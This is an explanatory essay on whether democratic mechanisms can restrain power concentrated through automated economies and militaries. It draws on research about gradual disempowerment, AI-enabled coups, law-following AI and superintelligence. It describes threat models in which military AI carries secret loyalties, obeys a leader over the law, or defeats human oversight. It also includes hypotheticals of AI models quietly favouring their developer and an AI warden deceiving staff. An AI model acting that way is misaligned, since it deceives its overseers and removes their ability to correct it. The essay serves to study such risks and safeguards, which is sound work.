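# Whether democratic mechanisms can check concentration of power through automated economic and military systems

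## What is automated, who controls it, and what counts as a democratic check

Democratic mechanisms are the procedures through which the people of a country choose, direct and remove those who govern them. They include elections, parliaments, courts and referendums. All of them developed in states that depended on human work. Governments needed people to grow food, pay taxes, keep records and fight, and those people could refuse. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have led researchers to ask how effective these mechanisms would remain if machines did most of that work and a small group controlled the machines. Much of the argument concerns *leverage*, meaning whatever people can withhold from rulers, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience.

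*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state roughly in line with their wishes. Explicit control is deliberate, and voting is the standard example. Implicit control comes from the state's reliance on people to staff and fund it, whether or not anyone means to exert pressure. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may well matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. If they are right, a country could keep all its elections and still lose most of what made its government responsive.

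### Automated economies and automated militaries

An automated system here means machines and software that do work people used to do, and that few or no people can stop by refusing to cooperate. This last condition matters more than the number of machines. A car plant full of robots still depends on people if a dozen technicians can halt it by walking out.

In an automated economy such systems would do most productive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how manufacturing could eventually be automated, with AI replacing the people who supervise machines and robots replacing those who make things by hand. The change would start slowly because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, a bottleneck that office work doesn't have. One rough measure of how far automation has gone is labour's share of national income, which in the United States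 had stayed near 60% for over a century, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. A more political measure is how many people a large undertaking has to persuade. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an enterprise has to convince its workers that the aim is good, or at least acceptable, which would be unnecessary with an AI workforce.

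An automated military is one that could conduct surveillance, supply itself and fight without the assent of many soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human forces restrain a government. If it badly mistreats the people from whom it recruits, its own troops may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints gradually. An army may automate surveillance and logistics long before it can do without infantry, and as long as it needs infantry, their refusal can still restrain the government.

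### Three routes to concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a small group decides matters for everyone and others cannot effectively contest its decisions. Hadshar uses a stricter definition, under which a few people would have to make all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would be only a step towards that. Concentrated power is entrenched when the ordinary means of removing rulers can no longer undo it. Dictatorships end partly because their human supporters waver, defect and die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime might avoid this problem by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly restocking its workforce from that copy.

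A small group could reach this position by seizing power suddenly. Hadshar lists three ways of gaining command of enough military AI to take over a state. Developers might train the systems to obey a head of state or an official instead of the law. Someone might give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until the coup. Or an attacker might hack many of them at once. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, the researcher Tom Davidson adds that a private group might build its own AI-controlled force. A *self-coup* is an unlawful seizure of full power by someone who already holds office. Hadshar concedes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, so the case for worry rests on the claim that coups fail there for lack of human accomplices, whom machines could replace.

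Step-by-step erosion is much better documented. A leader wins office lawfully and then dismantles checks such as the courts, the electoral commission and the independent press. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reported in January 2026 that autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years, and that almost 40% of the world's people lived in countries moving towards autocracy. Those leaders relied on human officials and police. Davidson worries that AI would make erosion easier, and one obvious reason is that a leader could replace the officials who now obstruct or delay it. Hadshar reads the record as showing that erosion all the way to dictatorship remains rare.

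The remaining route is gradual drift, which requires no plot. Firms and governments that replace people with AI outcompete those that hold back, according to Kulveit and colleagues. The firms that gain from this use their wealth to win policies that favour further automation. Politicians come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. People keep voting, but their votes have less and less influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketched a country where the candidate who offers the most pleasant material benefits wins each election while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A later critique of this literature, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that the gradual accounts share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. They do depend on it, because people would keep much of their leverage if progress stalled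 halfway, and there would be little time for drift if it came in one leap.

One route can also lead to another. A leader elected with money accumulated during drift may then erode the courts, leaving them too weak to resist a coup.

### Owning, operating and being obeyed

Writers on the subject usually have in mind the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military commanders as possible holders of such power. These people are in different positions, because there are at least three kinds of control over an automated system. A company may own the system, having built the model and kept the legal rights to it. A ministry or an army may operate it, giving it tasks from day to day. The third kind of control belongs to whoever the system obeys when instructions conflict.

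When staff are human, whoever gives the orders usually also controls the work. An employee knows who pays and who gives the orders, and can tell a journalist or a judge if the two conflict. Hadshar describes a hypothetical case in which orders and control are completely separate. A US government council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, which run on models supplied by a company called Apex. The models quietly favour Apex, in ways too subtle for weaker models to detect. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's own forecasts show economic collapse and the proposal is dropped. A law that regulated only the operator would apply to the council and miss Apex. Disputes over military AI in 2025 and 2026 have made the division between owner and operator a practical matter.

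Automated systems may also end up under no one's control. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI labour may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. A good deal of power would then pass to the systems themselves, and voters would have no official to remove.

### The democratic mechanisms

The mechanisms differ in who can set them going, in whether the result binds, and in whose cooperation it then needs.

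| Mechanism | Who starts it | Does it bind? | Who must carry out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | The legal timetable, or a government that calls an early vote | Yes | Incumbents, who must leave if they lose; officials and forces, who must obey the winners |
| Act of a legislature | Its members or the government | Yes, within the constitution | Ministries, agencies, police |
| Court ruling | Someone who brings a case | Yes | Often the government that lost the case |
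| Mandatory referendum | The constitution or a statute, once the authorities propose a certain kind of change | Usually | Government and legislature |
| Referendum at the authorities' choice | A president, a government, or a majority or minority in parliament | Depends on the law | The same authorities |
| Optional referendum, on a law already passed | Citizens, by collecting signatures | Usually | The government, which must drop the law if voters reject it |
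| Citizens' initiative, on the citizens' own proposal | Citizens, by collecting signatures | Usually | The legislature and ministries, which must supply money and detailed rules |
| Recall of an official | Citizens, in its fullest form | Yes | The official, who must go |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually a government or parliament | Seldom | Whoever set it up |

Voters choose between candidates, so someone who likes a candidate's tax policy but dislikes their defence policy cannot vote for one without the other. Elections also come at fixed intervals, and Hadshar suspects that very fast technical change could make the election cycle too slow to have much influence. Between elections, a legislature can question ministers and refuse them money, while a court can act only when someone brings a case.

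A *referendum* is a popular vote on a question of policy or constitution, whoever calls it. According to *Direct Democracy* (2008), a handbook from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, about half of all countries require one in some circumstances. Australia, Japan, Switzerland and Uruguay require one for every constitutional amendment. Elsewhere the authorities may choose whether to hold one. In Denmark a third of the members of parliament can force a binding vote on a bill that the majority has passed, which gives the opposition a way to challenge it. A vote is a *plebiscite* when the executive controls both the question and the timing, as when Augusto Pinochet asked Chileans in 1978 to endorse his rule.

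The word "optional" has two nearly opposite meanings when applied to referendums. International IDEA uses it for referendums that the authorities call without being required to. In Switzerland, it refers to referendums that citizens can force. *Direct Democracy* (2023), a government page from About Switzerland, explains that citizens who gather 50,000 valid signatures within 100 days of a law's publication can put that law to a national vote. The Swiss sense is the useful one here because it describes a check that citizens can use without anyone's permission.

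A citizens' initiative goes further, because citizens also write the proposal. The Swiss version needs 100,000 signatures in 18 months and can amend the constitution, though the authorities may put a counter-proposal beside it on the ballot. In 2008 International IDEA found that 37 countries had laws allowing initiatives or similar citizen-led votes, but only four used them often: Italy, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Uruguay. Signature thresholds are part of the reason. Where the law requires signatures from more than 15% of registered voters, almost nothing reaches the ballot. The *agenda initiative* is weaker, because it requires a legislature to consider a proposal but leaves the decision to its members.

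Recall, the rarest of these instruments, lets voters remove an official before the term ends. In 2004, about 2.4 million Venezuelans triggered a recall vote against their president, but only 40.6% of voters supported removal and he stayed in office.

In a citizens' assembly, citizens drawn by lot study a question, usually with expert help, and then make a recommendation or, occasionally, a decision. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) treats such assemblies as a complement to elected institutions and notes that they can be a step towards a referendum. Most assemblies can offer informed judgement but have no other power.

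### Deciding and enforcing

Most of the problems are in the last column of the table. A vote records a decision that other people then have to carry out, and they may not want to.

The clearest evidence comes from American states, where officials ignore or substantially alter many initiatives that voters have passed. In *When Does Government Limit the Impact of Voter Initiatives?*, Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins (2004) argue that initiatives are often held because powerful officials have blocked a policy in the legislature, and that those same officials can end up responsible for carrying it out. They conclude that an initiative has negligible effect if it requires money and the legislature withholds it. Vague wording also makes it easier for officials to avoid doing what voters intended. Officials can comply fully, partially or not at all, depending on their own preferences as well as on what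 the voters approved.

Officials can also try to make ballot initiatives harder to use. Matsusaka (2025) describes how some legislators advanced laws to do this after voters in various states had legalised marijuana, raised the minimum wage, expanded public health insurance and protected abortion rights.

Whether a referendum is legally binding is a poor guide to whether a government will follow the result. According to a Council of Europe (2018) paper, governments treat most referendums as politically binding even when the law calls them advisory. The French and Dutch votes of 2005 against the European Union's constitutional treaty were advisory, and International IDEA cites them as results that a democratic government could hardly disregard. Denmark and Ireland, however, responded to unwelcome results on European treaties by holding a second vote on a slightly different question. Governments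 followed the advisory votes because they expected ignoring them to be politically damaging.

Automation could make enforcement easier or harder, because enforcement has always depended on people, such as the treasurer who releases funds, the clerk who certifies a count, and the soldier who refuses to clear a square. An automated ministry that obeyed the law might carry out an initiative exactly as written, without the foot-dragging that Gerber and colleagues describe. If it instead obeyed a president who had lost the vote, there might be nobody left inside the ministry to object.

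There are four views on this problem. One is that rulers who no longer need people can ignore their votes, because rulers accept losing a vote only when they expect the harm to them from defying it to outweigh the benefit of staying in power. Another is that elected institutions can still check power if they write the rules for automated systems while officials and soldiers are still human. Supporters of direct democracy think the missing check is a popular vote that citizens can start themselves, which Switzerland and many US states adopted to curb business interests' hold over legislatures. Their critics think popular votes are the wrong check, and can point to the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers, who in 2016 reviewed a series of troubling referendums and found that most aimed to concentrate power and weaken parliament's control.

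## The view that rulers who no longer need people can ignore their votes

During the nineteenth century, rich elites in most Western countries gave the vote to people much poorer than themselves, who then used it to raise taxes. In Britain, which widened its franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. One explanation is that the rich extended the vote because they feared a revolution. If so, the vote has always depended on what people could do to their rulers, and rulers with nothing to fear from the public could ignore it.

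### Votes as a concession under threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model in which a rich elite governs and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth. In quiet years, it would destroy so much that the poor would gain nothing. In dangerous years, which occur at random with probability *q*, the poor would be better off revolting than accepting things as they are.

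In a dangerous year, the elite can keep power and pay the poor out of taxes on itself, or it can give them the vote, after which the majority sets taxes. Payments cost the elite less, but the poor know the payments will stop in the next quiet year, and nothing holds the elite to a promise to continue them. The vote solves this problem because the majority still sets taxes in quiet years.

There is an exact point at which payments are no longer enough to prevent a revolution. Let *D* be a poor person's yearly income in a democracy, *T* the part of it that comes from redistribution, *β* the weight that person gives to next year's income relative to this year's, and *q* the share of years that are dangerous for the elite. The most the elite can offer without giving up power is worth *D* − *β*(1 − *q*)*T* a year, where the subtracted term is the redistribution the poor expect to lose in quiet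 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 75, *T* is 25, *β* is 0.9, and a revolution would leave each poor person with 66 a year. If one year in five is dangerous, the elite's best offer is worth 57, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If four years in five are dangerous, the offer is worth 70.5 and the elite can keep its power. The offer equals the value of a revolution when three years in five are dangerous.

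A working class that is always ready to revolt gets money but not the vote, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, built a welfare state.

The model is about the nineteenth century, but it applies fairly directly to automation. In the example, a poor person with neither votes nor payments has 50 a year. If surveillance and autonomous weapons meant that a revolution would leave people with less than 50, the elite would have no reason to offer them anything. A generous elite might still pay everyone an income, but that income would resemble the payments in the model, which last only as long as the threat of revolution does.

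Most people in rich countries already have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take it back, because once people have votes and parties it is relatively hard to shut them out. They dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where democracy may not last, because redistribution gives the rich a reason to mount a coup. Whether the rich attempt one depends on how hard it is, and much of the difficulty has come from the need to win over other people.

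Acemoglu and Robinson consider three explanations besides fear of revolution: that the elite's values changed, that rival factions within the elite brought in new voters to beat each other, and that the middle class drove reform. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that the threat of revolution was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote. *Democratization and the threat of revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2025) reviews attempts to test the theory. It reports mixed results from studies of stock-market reactions and more support from other studies.

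The rival explanations have different implications for automation. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) argues that elites may extend secure rights because they want ordinary people to invest. Automation could remove that motive too, if the owners of the machines already had all the capital they needed. In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), by contrast, elections arise as a way for members of a ruling elite to share power, even when citizens pose no threat of rebellion. Such elections could continue after the public lost its leverage, but they would depend on being useful to the powerful, which is a much weaker guarantee for everyone else.

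### How the ties loosen while voting continues

Revolution is a last resort, but states also depend on their citizens in more routine ways. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. A state that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues then trace how automation would affect three areas where states depend on citizens: taxation, the security forces and the law.

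A government funded by its people's taxes benefits when they are skilled and productive. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most of the revenue would come from the companies that ran them, and the government would lose much of its financial reason to educate anyone. It could tax those companies and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them, which would shift economic leverage from citizens to the state. The payments could keep people comfortable as long as the government wanted to support them, but would not give them any way to ensure that it continued to do so.

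Automation could weaken the public's position well before it replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and break it up before it grew large enough to exert pressure. Protest depends partly on numbers, so a government that can stop people from gathering does not have to decide whether to fire on them.

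The law restrains governments because people write it, interpret it and enforce it, using their own judgement at each stage. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts, and governments might come to use it to draft statutes or even decide cases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law would become too complicated for people to use without AI. A citizen can demand that an official explain a decision. If an AI system made the decision, a meaningful review might require another AI system, and the citizen would have to trust that one too.

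All of this could happen without anyone cancelling an election. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have less and less influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to secure basic needs and freedoms. Relative disempowerment might be quite pleasant, with less crime and better public services. It would also be hard to campaign against, since voters would have few complaints about their own lives. Meanwhile, the government would have less and less to lose by withdrawing civil liberties.

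Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that people who had fought for decades to win political power would surely refuse to give it up. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States is unlikely to abolish the vote, but expects the damage to happen earlier, when candidates are selected. Small groups within the parties already make that choice. If those groups came to rely on biased AI systems run by large technology companies, voters would be choosing among candidates acceptable to those companies. This only partly answers the objection, because voters who noticed the bias could still back outsiders. The scenario also requires that voters fail to notice the bias or are content enough not to mind it.

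Drago and Laine (2025) make a more pessimistic argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and has some reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out. A state that got its income from AI would have neither reason to invest in its people.

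A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human being, as parents probably will when it comes to teachers. Drago and Laine answer that the problem is funding, since governments pay for schools partly because educated children grow up to be taxable adults. They also suggest watching how much government revenue comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies' share reached levels like those for oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

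Norway, however, is among the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. This leaves a gap in the argument, because their list of reasons why rulers care about people includes the power to affect who governs. A government that can lose an election has a reason to please voters even if it doesn't need their work. Loss of economic value explains why rulers might want to ignore votes, but showing that they could do so and stay in power requires an argument about force.

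### Taking power without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make that argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

One is to replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey a single leader. This can happen without anyone intending a coup. In one of the Forethought researchers' scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. The researchers do not think that AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default, and they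 expect considerable pressure to make military systems follow the law. They worry more about deployments in wartime or other emergencies, when there would be less scrutiny, and about questions that have no agreed answer, such as whom a machine should obey if a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

Another way is to give the systems a secret loyalty. The researchers think this would have been very hard to do undetected in 2025, when it took a lot of work by many people. It would be easier if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Outside auditors might also have weaker tools than the company they were auditing.

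The third danger is exclusive access. Many actors with equally good AI could keep one another in check, but the best systems may be available only to a few executives or officials, who could use them for strategy, persuasion or cyber operations. A ruler with such access might not need to defy voters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the election results are genuine for most of the story, as a head of state wins landslide victories through superior campaigning, prosecutes opponents selectively and eventually dissolves the legislature.

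A coup could succeed without a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Opposition after the coup would also have less effect than usual. Strikes hurt a new regime because it needs the strikers, and AI workers could replace them. The regime could eventually replace its own supporters too, so it would not have to bargain with generals and party bosses as dictators normally do.

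The researchers say that all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that the ones involving loyalty also depend on governments and armies using such AI widely. They think safeguards could make the risk very low if introduced early enough. They claim that a small group could take over without safeguards, which could be true even if most leaders would never try.

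Dickens makes an extreme version of the argument in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, built the first one and the head of the project decided to take power. The president could send the army, but the ASI could defeat it. Congress could order the agency to hand the system over, but the agency could refuse. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the system chose to allow it, and Dickens thinks this holds whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first.

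He sees two possible ways out. AI might improve slowly, with control widely spread and each new generation too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate it. That would require people to make its commitment to democracy very hard to change, so they could not easily correct a mistake in how they had defined it.

Several readers disputed the example. One argued that DARPA's staff would hand such a system to the government, that officials would step in long before it was finished, and that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States. Dickens replied that DARPA was only a stand-in for whoever builds the system first. The comparison with the bomb offers limited reassurance, because a bomb cannot collect taxes, run a ministry or guard a building, and Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of people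 to do those things. The point about early intervention is stronger, but it depends on officials recognising the danger in time. Intervention would also give the government control of the system, which may create another problem.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for ASI because they expect it to give its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, including nuclear-armed ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it did, the people controlling it would also have an unprecedented advantage over everyone at home. A race would make this worse because the work would have to be quick and secret. They do not argue that ASI would be decisive. They say that would take a very sudden leap in military capability, large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. With more gradual progress,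 rival states could keep up.

### The compliance condition

It is possible to put the main parts of this view into a single inequality, the *compliance condition*. Suppose a ruler has just lost a vote and is deciding whether to leave. Let *G* be the value to the ruler of staying in power. Let *p* be the probability that the forces refuse to help and *L* the ruler's loss if they do. Let *Y* be the country's yearly output and *s* the share of it that citizens can withhold. The ruler yields when

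*pL* + *sY* ≥ *G*.

The left-hand side is the ruler's expected loss from defying the vote. We can compare four countries using *G* = 50, *L* = 100 and *Y* = 100.

| What still depends on people | *p* | *s* | *pL* + *sY* | Does the ruler yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forces and the economy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 + 40 = 70 | Yes |
| Only the economy | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 + 40 = 42 | No |
| Only the forces | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 + 5 = 35 | No |
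| Neither | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2 + 5 = 7 | No |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities for a real government. The results in the two middle rows are sensitive to the numbers chosen. If staying in power were worth 40 instead of 50, the ruler with automated forces and a human economy would yield. The bottom row is much less sensitive, because the ruler there would yield only if staying in power were worth 7 or less.

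The example holds output fixed, which is unrealistic because automation is meant to increase it. If output grew eightfold while the citizens' share fell to 5%, they could still withhold 40, as before. But control of a country eight times as rich would presumably be worth more. If *G* grew in proportion, it would be 400, and withholding 40 would matter little. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people may be richer than ever and still lose their influence.

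Rulers have to estimate the probability of refusal, and they may get it wrong. A ruler may defy a vote and fall because the army was less loyal than expected, or leave office when the army would have obeyed. Automation would presumably reduce this uncertainty, because an owner can test a machine's obedience in advance more easily than a general can test a battalion's. The value of staying in power also varies, since a leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office has much more to lose than one who expects a pension.

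The condition omits several things that have restrained rulers in practice, including norms. Some leaders would not defy a vote even if they were sure of success, because they believe they ought to obey it. The inequality treats such a leader as someone with a low *G*, which is a rather crude way to represent a moral belief. It does account for norms among soldiers and officials, through *p*, but only while people hold those jobs.

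The view also omits rival elites. A president who ignored a vote might face opposition from governors, companies or a second party with comparable AI systems of their own. Defying the vote would then be risky even if the president no longer needed workers or soldiers, and elections might survive as the elites' way of settling who governs. The pessimistic view therefore depends on the arguments that the ruler would have exclusive access to such systems.

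Foreign powers are missing too. Hadshar told Qureshi that Nazi Germany fell because other countries conquered it, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because it was losing a visible competition with states that ran things differently. A single dominant state would face no such pressure. Hadshar also said that if AI tools made it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could act more quickly and effectively than it ever has. In the inequality, this would raise the share of output that people could actually withhold, though coup plotters could use the same tools.

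### If automation is slow or partial

No country matches the bottom row of the table, and some researchers doubt that anyone alive today will live in one that does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting businesses and individuals to use them. These happen at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to unfold over decades. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI.

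If they are right, citizens will be able to withhold a large share of output for a long time. A ruler who defied a vote would still need workers to run power stations, hospitals and ports, and could not replace strikers because the machines to do their jobs would not yet be installed. Voters would also have several elections in which to respond to the changes. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that people have a lot of collective agency over how AI transforms the economy and democracy, which is more plausible if the change takes decades than if it takes a few years.

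The two researchers have a more basic disagreement with Dickens. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that warnings about catastrophe often confuse an AI system's capability, or what it can do in principle, with its power. What a system actually brings about depends on the environment in which people place it, including what they allow it to control. Dickens reasons directly from a system's intelligence to its ability to defeat an army. The two researchers see many steps in between, and people can stop at any of them. Katzke and Futerman's conditions partly support this view, since under them there is no decisive advantage without a sudden leap.

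Pessimists reply that the gradual version of their argument already assumes a slow pace. More time helps only if people use it, and the early signs might mislead them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. While wages were rising, workers would have good reason to think their position was improving. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for occupations they believe AI will soon take over, and firms to stop paying for such training. People's bargaining power could then fall some years before AI can do the work.

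Another reply is that armies could automate before the rest of the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly about the economy as a whole. The Forethought researchers accept that armed forces will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but they expect competition between states to overcome that caution, and a few automated units might be enough for a coup. A country could then be in the second row of the table, with a human workforce and an automated army. The result in that row is 42 against 50, close enough that a determined general strike might change it. Slow automation of the economy would make it much harder to hold power after a coup, but it would do less to prevent an attempt.

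A further reply is that the pace may change. The possibility that worries people most is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The Forethought researchers think this could bring many dangerous capabilities at about the same time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defends the comparison with earlier technologies "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of this kind. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The reassuring forecast therefore depends on no such discontinuity occurring, and neither side claims to be able to rule one out.

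*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but rejects their conclusion because it does not consider this the important question. The same objection could apply to votes, because the labour market is a reasonable guide to how much output citizens can withhold but a poor guide to whether a president's security forces would refuse an order.

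Governments can also overreact. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* about the downsides of emergency measures against new technology, and favour making society more resilient through ordinary policy. Forethought has an overlapping concern. A government that put all advanced AI into a single national project to keep it out of dangerous hands would create the concentration that makes a coup easier.

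Much also depends on who supervises the AI. If most jobs become jobs controlling AI, millions of people will still be able to stop the machines they look after. Forethought expects the reverse inside the leading AI companies, where a few executives might direct an enormous automated workforce. Both forecasts could be correct. Hospitals and warehouses might have many human supervisors while the data centres that serve the government have almost none. A strike by the supervisors would then badly damage the economy without affecting the systems that keep the ruler in office.

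## The view that elected institutions can hold if they set the rules before automation

The systems that could keep a defeated ruler in office do not exist yet, and legislatures can still influence how companies build them and how governments buy them. Some people who accept most of the argument about lost leverage therefore think elected institutions can survive the loss. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society that runs on machines, calls the need for human cooperation an implicit guardrail and proposes adding explicit ones before automation removes it.

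Timing matters because a legislature needs someone to carry out its laws. If it restricts military AI now, human officials will write the contracts and human officers will notice if a president ignores the restrictions. If it waits until automation has replaced those people, enforcement will depend on the systems the legislature is trying to restrict.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

The main proposal is *law-following AI*, which means AI built to refuse unlawful orders, even from those who operate it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents with government power should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent could follow a broad body of law as written, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, because current models can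 read statutes and judgments. Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code.

Existing law restrains officials partly by threatening punishment, which would not deter an AI henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff it deceived are not liable, and some states are immune from such claims.

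A government could try to punish the AI agent itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists disabling it, confiscating its assets and destroying it among the possible sanctions, but finds many difficulties in designing them. An agent with a built-in commitment to the law would, at least in theory, comply even without the threat of a sanction. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out a similar idea in the ordinary law of agency, where people who act for others keep their own duty to obey the law, so that those they serve cannot profit by having them break it.

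O'Keefe and colleagues would have the government test agents before deployment and reject any that scored below a set minimum. They most want this for jobs where a lawless agent could threaten people's lives or liberty. Courts could also cancel directives issued by AI henchmen, and Congress could require government agents to run on chips that reject uncertified agents. They doubt that the simpler option of keeping AI agents out of government altogether would last, because foreign rivals would use them and officials might need AI to supervise the AI in private hands.

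### Dividing supply and command

An army of machines that appear to follow the law would offer little protection if its supplier had secretly made it loyal to someone else. Forethought recommends buying military systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider could subvert enough systems to carry out a coup. The providers would also have to design their products independently. If three robot makers all relied on one company's AI for engineering, that company could compromise the robots of all three.

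The next step is to limit how many systems one person may direct. In one arrangement Forethought describes, each junior officer would command a small group of machines, so a general who wanted a large force would have to go through many human subordinates, any of whom could refuse. This keeps much of what restrains an army today, but it gives up some of the speed and coordination that armies want from automation.

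The alternative is to let a large force act as a unit but require several senior officials to approve its orders. Bigger changes to the force's objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Much would depend on who appoints the officials, because a president who could replace them one by one would eventually find enough willing to approve the order.

Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human troops would have to handle any domestic insurrection. A hard-wired off switch could stop the weapons without relying on their judgement. Both measures are easier to state and test than a general duty to obey the law, but even a ban on domestic use could have dangerous, unforeseen exceptions.

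### Access, audits and expiry dates

Better laws may achieve little if only the executive has the AI needed to check compliance. *Liberty by Design* predicts that a government department with superintelligent staff would be too strong for a legislature that still works at human speed. It recommends that legislatures and courts use AI to expand their own oversight, with people still in charge. Forethought proposes giving trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, auditors and regulators, the same access to AI as the head of state and the AI company's executives. Dangerous military and cyber capabilities would remain restricted, but several bodies would supervise their use. Equal access also has to include computing power, since a president who can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over an opposition that can run ten.

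The most capable systems will exist inside AI companies before anyone else can use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could accumulate power by using these systems internally without outsiders noticing. It recommends internal rules on who may use them, a board to supervise their use, and reports to government agencies before internal use begins. New legislation may not always be necessary. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some only proposed, and found that most could cover internal use if "deploy" is read broadly.

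Dickens sketches a plan to keep AI progress slow and control of AI widely spread. Everyone would get a personal AI assistant that fell short of superintelligence, and then each small improvement as it came. A developer that kept a new version for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens puts the chance of this working at perhaps 1–10%. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives reasons for pessimism, including rising hardware costs, developers' incentives to keep their systems private and the greater danger of misuse. The plan would also need an international agreement to keep progress slow, and Dickens would rather use such an agreement to pause development.

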